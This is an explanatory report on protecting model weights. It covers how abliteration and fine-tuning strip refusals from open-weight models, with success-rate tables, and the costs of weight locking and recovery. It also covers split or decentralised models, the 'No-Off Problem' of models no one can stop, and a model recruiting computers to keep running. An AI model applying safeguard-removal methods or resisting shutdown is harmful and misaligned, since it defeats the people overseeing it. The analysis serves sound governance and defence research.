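The effort needed to remove safeguards is hard to measure. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several published defences and concluded that tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. They recommend that researchers claim protection only against specific, carefully tested threats.

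*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two defences against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. TAR simulates hostile fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM is designed to make hostile fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities. The more effective attack, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads to refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered before and after this edit.

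| Test | Ordinary safety tuning | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three tests. TAR did better, though the paper's analysis of smaller attacks gives higher figures of 68 percent on AdvBench and 77 percent on HarmBench for the same full search against TAR.

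The researchers tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked, so these figures apply to a persistent attacker. When they chose a single version in advance, the attack succeeded on 58 percent of BeaverTails requests against SEAM and 6 percent against TAR. Adding resistance to abliteration during training reduced the attacks' success by 10 to 20 percent.

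Both defences trained the model to keep refusing without removing the underlying knowledge. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data. Casper and colleagues find this promising for whole areas of science, such as biology relevant to weapons, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. One attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering is also difficult where attackers and defenders use the same skills, as in cybersecurity.

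### Locking the weights

Apple researchers have tried to make every kind of fine-tuning more expensive. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as locked with a factor of κ if adapting it to any task costs at least κ times as much as adapting the original. The locked model must also perform almost as well as the original, and the lock must hold even if the attacker knows exactly how it works.

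A computer running a model can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but during training it has to keep or recalculate them to work out how to change the weights. The method uses this difference by replacing each feed-forward layer with a chain of about 140 much thinner layers, trained to give nearly the same output with about the same number of weights. The longer chain produces far more activations to store during training.

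A developer could use a simpler lock, inserting a random matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring layers, as UPMs do between blocks. This fails if someone has copies of both layers from the same time, because multiplying the layers together cancels the random matrix.

The main tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. Locking reduced its score on MMLU exam questions from 40.3 to 36.8 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on encyclopedia text, it never did as well as the fine-tuned original. The locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much computation to reach its best result as the original needed to match it. It also took 109 times as long to run, although better software would narrow that gap.

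In a larger model, replacing each layer with a single layer of a different type slowed learning per token as much as the long chains did, so some of this resistance didn't come from the chains. Their extra depth added only time and memory. That depth also slowed ordinary use of the model. With 8 billion weights, the locked model took about a fifth longer to read a 32,000-token text, but three and a half times as long to read a single 1,024-token text.

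An attacker can also unlock the model by training ordinary layers to imitate the locked ones. In Sakamoto and colleagues' test, this took 7.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations, about 50 times as many as one of their fine-tuning runs and slightly more than locking the model had taken. They call this a lower bound because the recovered model was still improving when they stopped. But they tested only one small model and one kind of recovery, and a better method might need fewer operations.

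Fifty runs provides limited protection. A graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish the recovery in a little over five hours, which costs about $10 at $2 an hour. The recovery used about a fifth of the computing recommended under a standard rule for training a model of this size from scratch. If that fraction also held for a model with 70 billion weights, recovery would cost around $160,000. Only one person would have to pay this, because everyone else could download the result.

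Someone who only wants to remove refusals may not need to unlock the model. They could fine-tune the locked version, which would cost only a few thousand dollars even at 109 times the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues estimate. The lock is also unlikely to hinder abliteration much, which involves no training.

Locking preserves more of the benefits of open release than splitting does, because people can still run the model privately and examine its weights. But harmless fine-tuning requires the same extra resources as harmful fine-tuning.

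Cheng and colleagues propose a different compromise, in which users download a model that works properly only with the owner's permission for each request. Users could delete a simple permission check, so the check has to be inseparable from the model's calculations. They prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted requests. Their first practical version relies on identifying unauthorised copies afterwards, which is better suited to collecting payment than to preventing harm.

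### What splitting adds to ordinary hosting

A company that hosts a model on its own servers already keeps the weights from its users. It can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. Splitting the weights wouldn't stop users from misusing the model through prompts, fine-tuning services or distillation.

Compared with single-company hosting, splitting adds protection only against those who could otherwise get the complete weights: the company's staff, thieves and the company itself. Better security might protect against staff and thieves about as well, with less trouble. But internal security cannot stop the company's leaders from ordering a version without safeguards. Splitting can stop them if the other holders are independent and the company has no full copy.

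Hosting in a TEE is a strong alternative to splitting for the first two purposes. The weights stay encrypted in storage and only the protected processor decrypts them, so an employee or thief who copies the files cannot use them. The model also runs at nearly normal speed. But the company usually controls the decryption key, so it can still load the weights elsewhere.

The holders could close that gap by splitting the key among themselves and releasing it only to a TEE that proves it is running software they have approved. They could then veto changes to the model without having to run it on split weights. This would still depend on the hardware being secure and on the company not having kept a copy of the weights from training. But for a large model that has to answer quickly, it looks more practical than MPC.

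### Inspecting a split model

Long presents jointly trained models as a way to combine the revenue of closed models with the benefits of open source. Jointly trained models let more people take part in training and ownership, but users can't run them privately, change them without permission or examine their weights.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents some safety evaluations, such as checking the activations for unwanted correlations. They also warn that UPMs could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown or a forensic investigation. As a remedy, they suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behavior and enforce rules on its use, with public measurements that outsiders can verify. Like other safety tests, this monitoring could miss a model with a secret trigger.

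How much the holders can inspect depends on how they split the model. With fixed shards, Ada, Ben and Cleo can each examine their own layers, and they can compare activations if all three agree. UPMs make this harder, because activations measured in different periods don't match. With secret shares, every inspection has to run as a slow joint computation.

A jointly trained model could be more transparent than most open-weight models in one respect. Long argues that its data and training methods would be public, so users would know about any alterations. Publishing them would not remove the risk of a secretly poisoned model, although he thinks it would, because they describe only the training the group intended. The attack that Ersoy and colleagues simulated didn't touch the training data.

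### Switching off a split model

If a model is split among three people, any one of them can stop it by disconnecting their server. An open network is designed to survive disconnections. If it has ten copies of each block, stopping the model requires removing all ten copies of at least one block before newcomers replace them.

Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of his approach. A few people can shut down a data centre, but a decentralised model keeps running as long as enough computers remain to hold all its parts. Participants who earn money from the model have a reason to stay, and newcomers have a reason to replace those who leave. He also discusses a model persuasive enough to recruit more computers, either because alignment failed or because its trainers designed it to.

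One proposed emergency measure against a dangerous training run is for outsiders to sabotage it. If the network checks only some contributions and relies on financial penalties to deter cheating, they could spend heavily to join repeatedly and submit bad corrections until the training failed. This wouldn't work if the network could check every contribution efficiently and accurately. Physical measures, such as cutting communication lines, might then be the only option.

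Relying on sabotage to stop a dangerous training run conflicts with the security of UPMs, since better checks would make the weights harder to steal but also the run harder to sabotage. Sabotaging training also would not stop a finished model that is already serving users.

Long nevertheless argues that his approach reduces the overall risk, because it makes training transparent, spreads decisions among many people and weakens the race between companies. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, are less optimistic. They distinguish cases where nobody can find a responsible person from cases where that person is known but can't change the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service whose software kept running on the Ethereum blockchain after a court sentenced its co-founder to more than five years in prison.

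In their view, laws addressed to developers or operators can't govern such systems, so the constraints have to be part of the protocol. People would also need a legitimate way to choose and challenge those constraints. For a split model, this might mean agreeing before training on who can order a shutdown and making every participant's software obey the order. Participants could still modify their software, and any group able to stop the model could abuse that power.

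The problem is still small in practice. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, less than the cost of one leading model. Epoch AI calculates that a simple method would take 5,000 years to train a 671-billion-weight model over home internet connections. Newer methods are far more efficient, and Hu and Rong mention a 72-billion-weight model trained over the public internet by participants who didn't trust one another.

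### What an attacker gains when open models are close behind

An attacker who can't steal a split model can download an open-weight one instead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

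Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen, so the private tests may be the better guide.

If these gaps persist, even perfect splitting would only delay an attacker who wants a given level of general ability. By Raschka's measure, an open model as good as today's best closed one should appear in about three months, and removing its safeguards would probably be cheap. Spending $6 million or more to rebuild a split model's missing layers would make sense only for an attacker who couldn't wait that long.

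Open models can already do some harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which one of them, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

A delay of three months can still be valuable if it gives defenders time to fix software or prepare for new threats. Splitting could also protect an unreleased model for longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open and closed models can also differ much more in particular skills than in general scores. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, while the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. A split model with a dangerous skill that no open model has would be worth protecting even if its overall score were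 ordinary.

The gap also depends on companies continuing to release their weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If governments restricted new releases, open models might fall further behind, and a split model would become a more attractive target.

### Who controls each kind of model

The table assumes that the original developer of a split model kept no full copy. It leaves out distillation, which users can attempt with any of these models.

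| Model | Who can copy it | Who can change it | Who can inspect the weights | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | Anyone, in their own copy | Anyone | Nobody, once people have downloaded it |
| Hosted by one company | The company, staff with full access and successful thieves | The company, and customers if it sells fine-tuning | The company and anyone it admits | The company |
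| Split into readable shards | Holders who together have every layer, or who can rebuild the missing ones | Each holder can change its own layers; training the whole model takes all the blocks | Each holder, for its own layers | Any holder whose layers have no other copy; in an open network, everyone running one of the blocks |
| Split into secret shares | Any group that reaches the threshold | Enough holders to run a joint training job | No holder alone; a group can do so through a joint computation or by reassembling the weights | Any group whose refusal leaves too few holders to run it |
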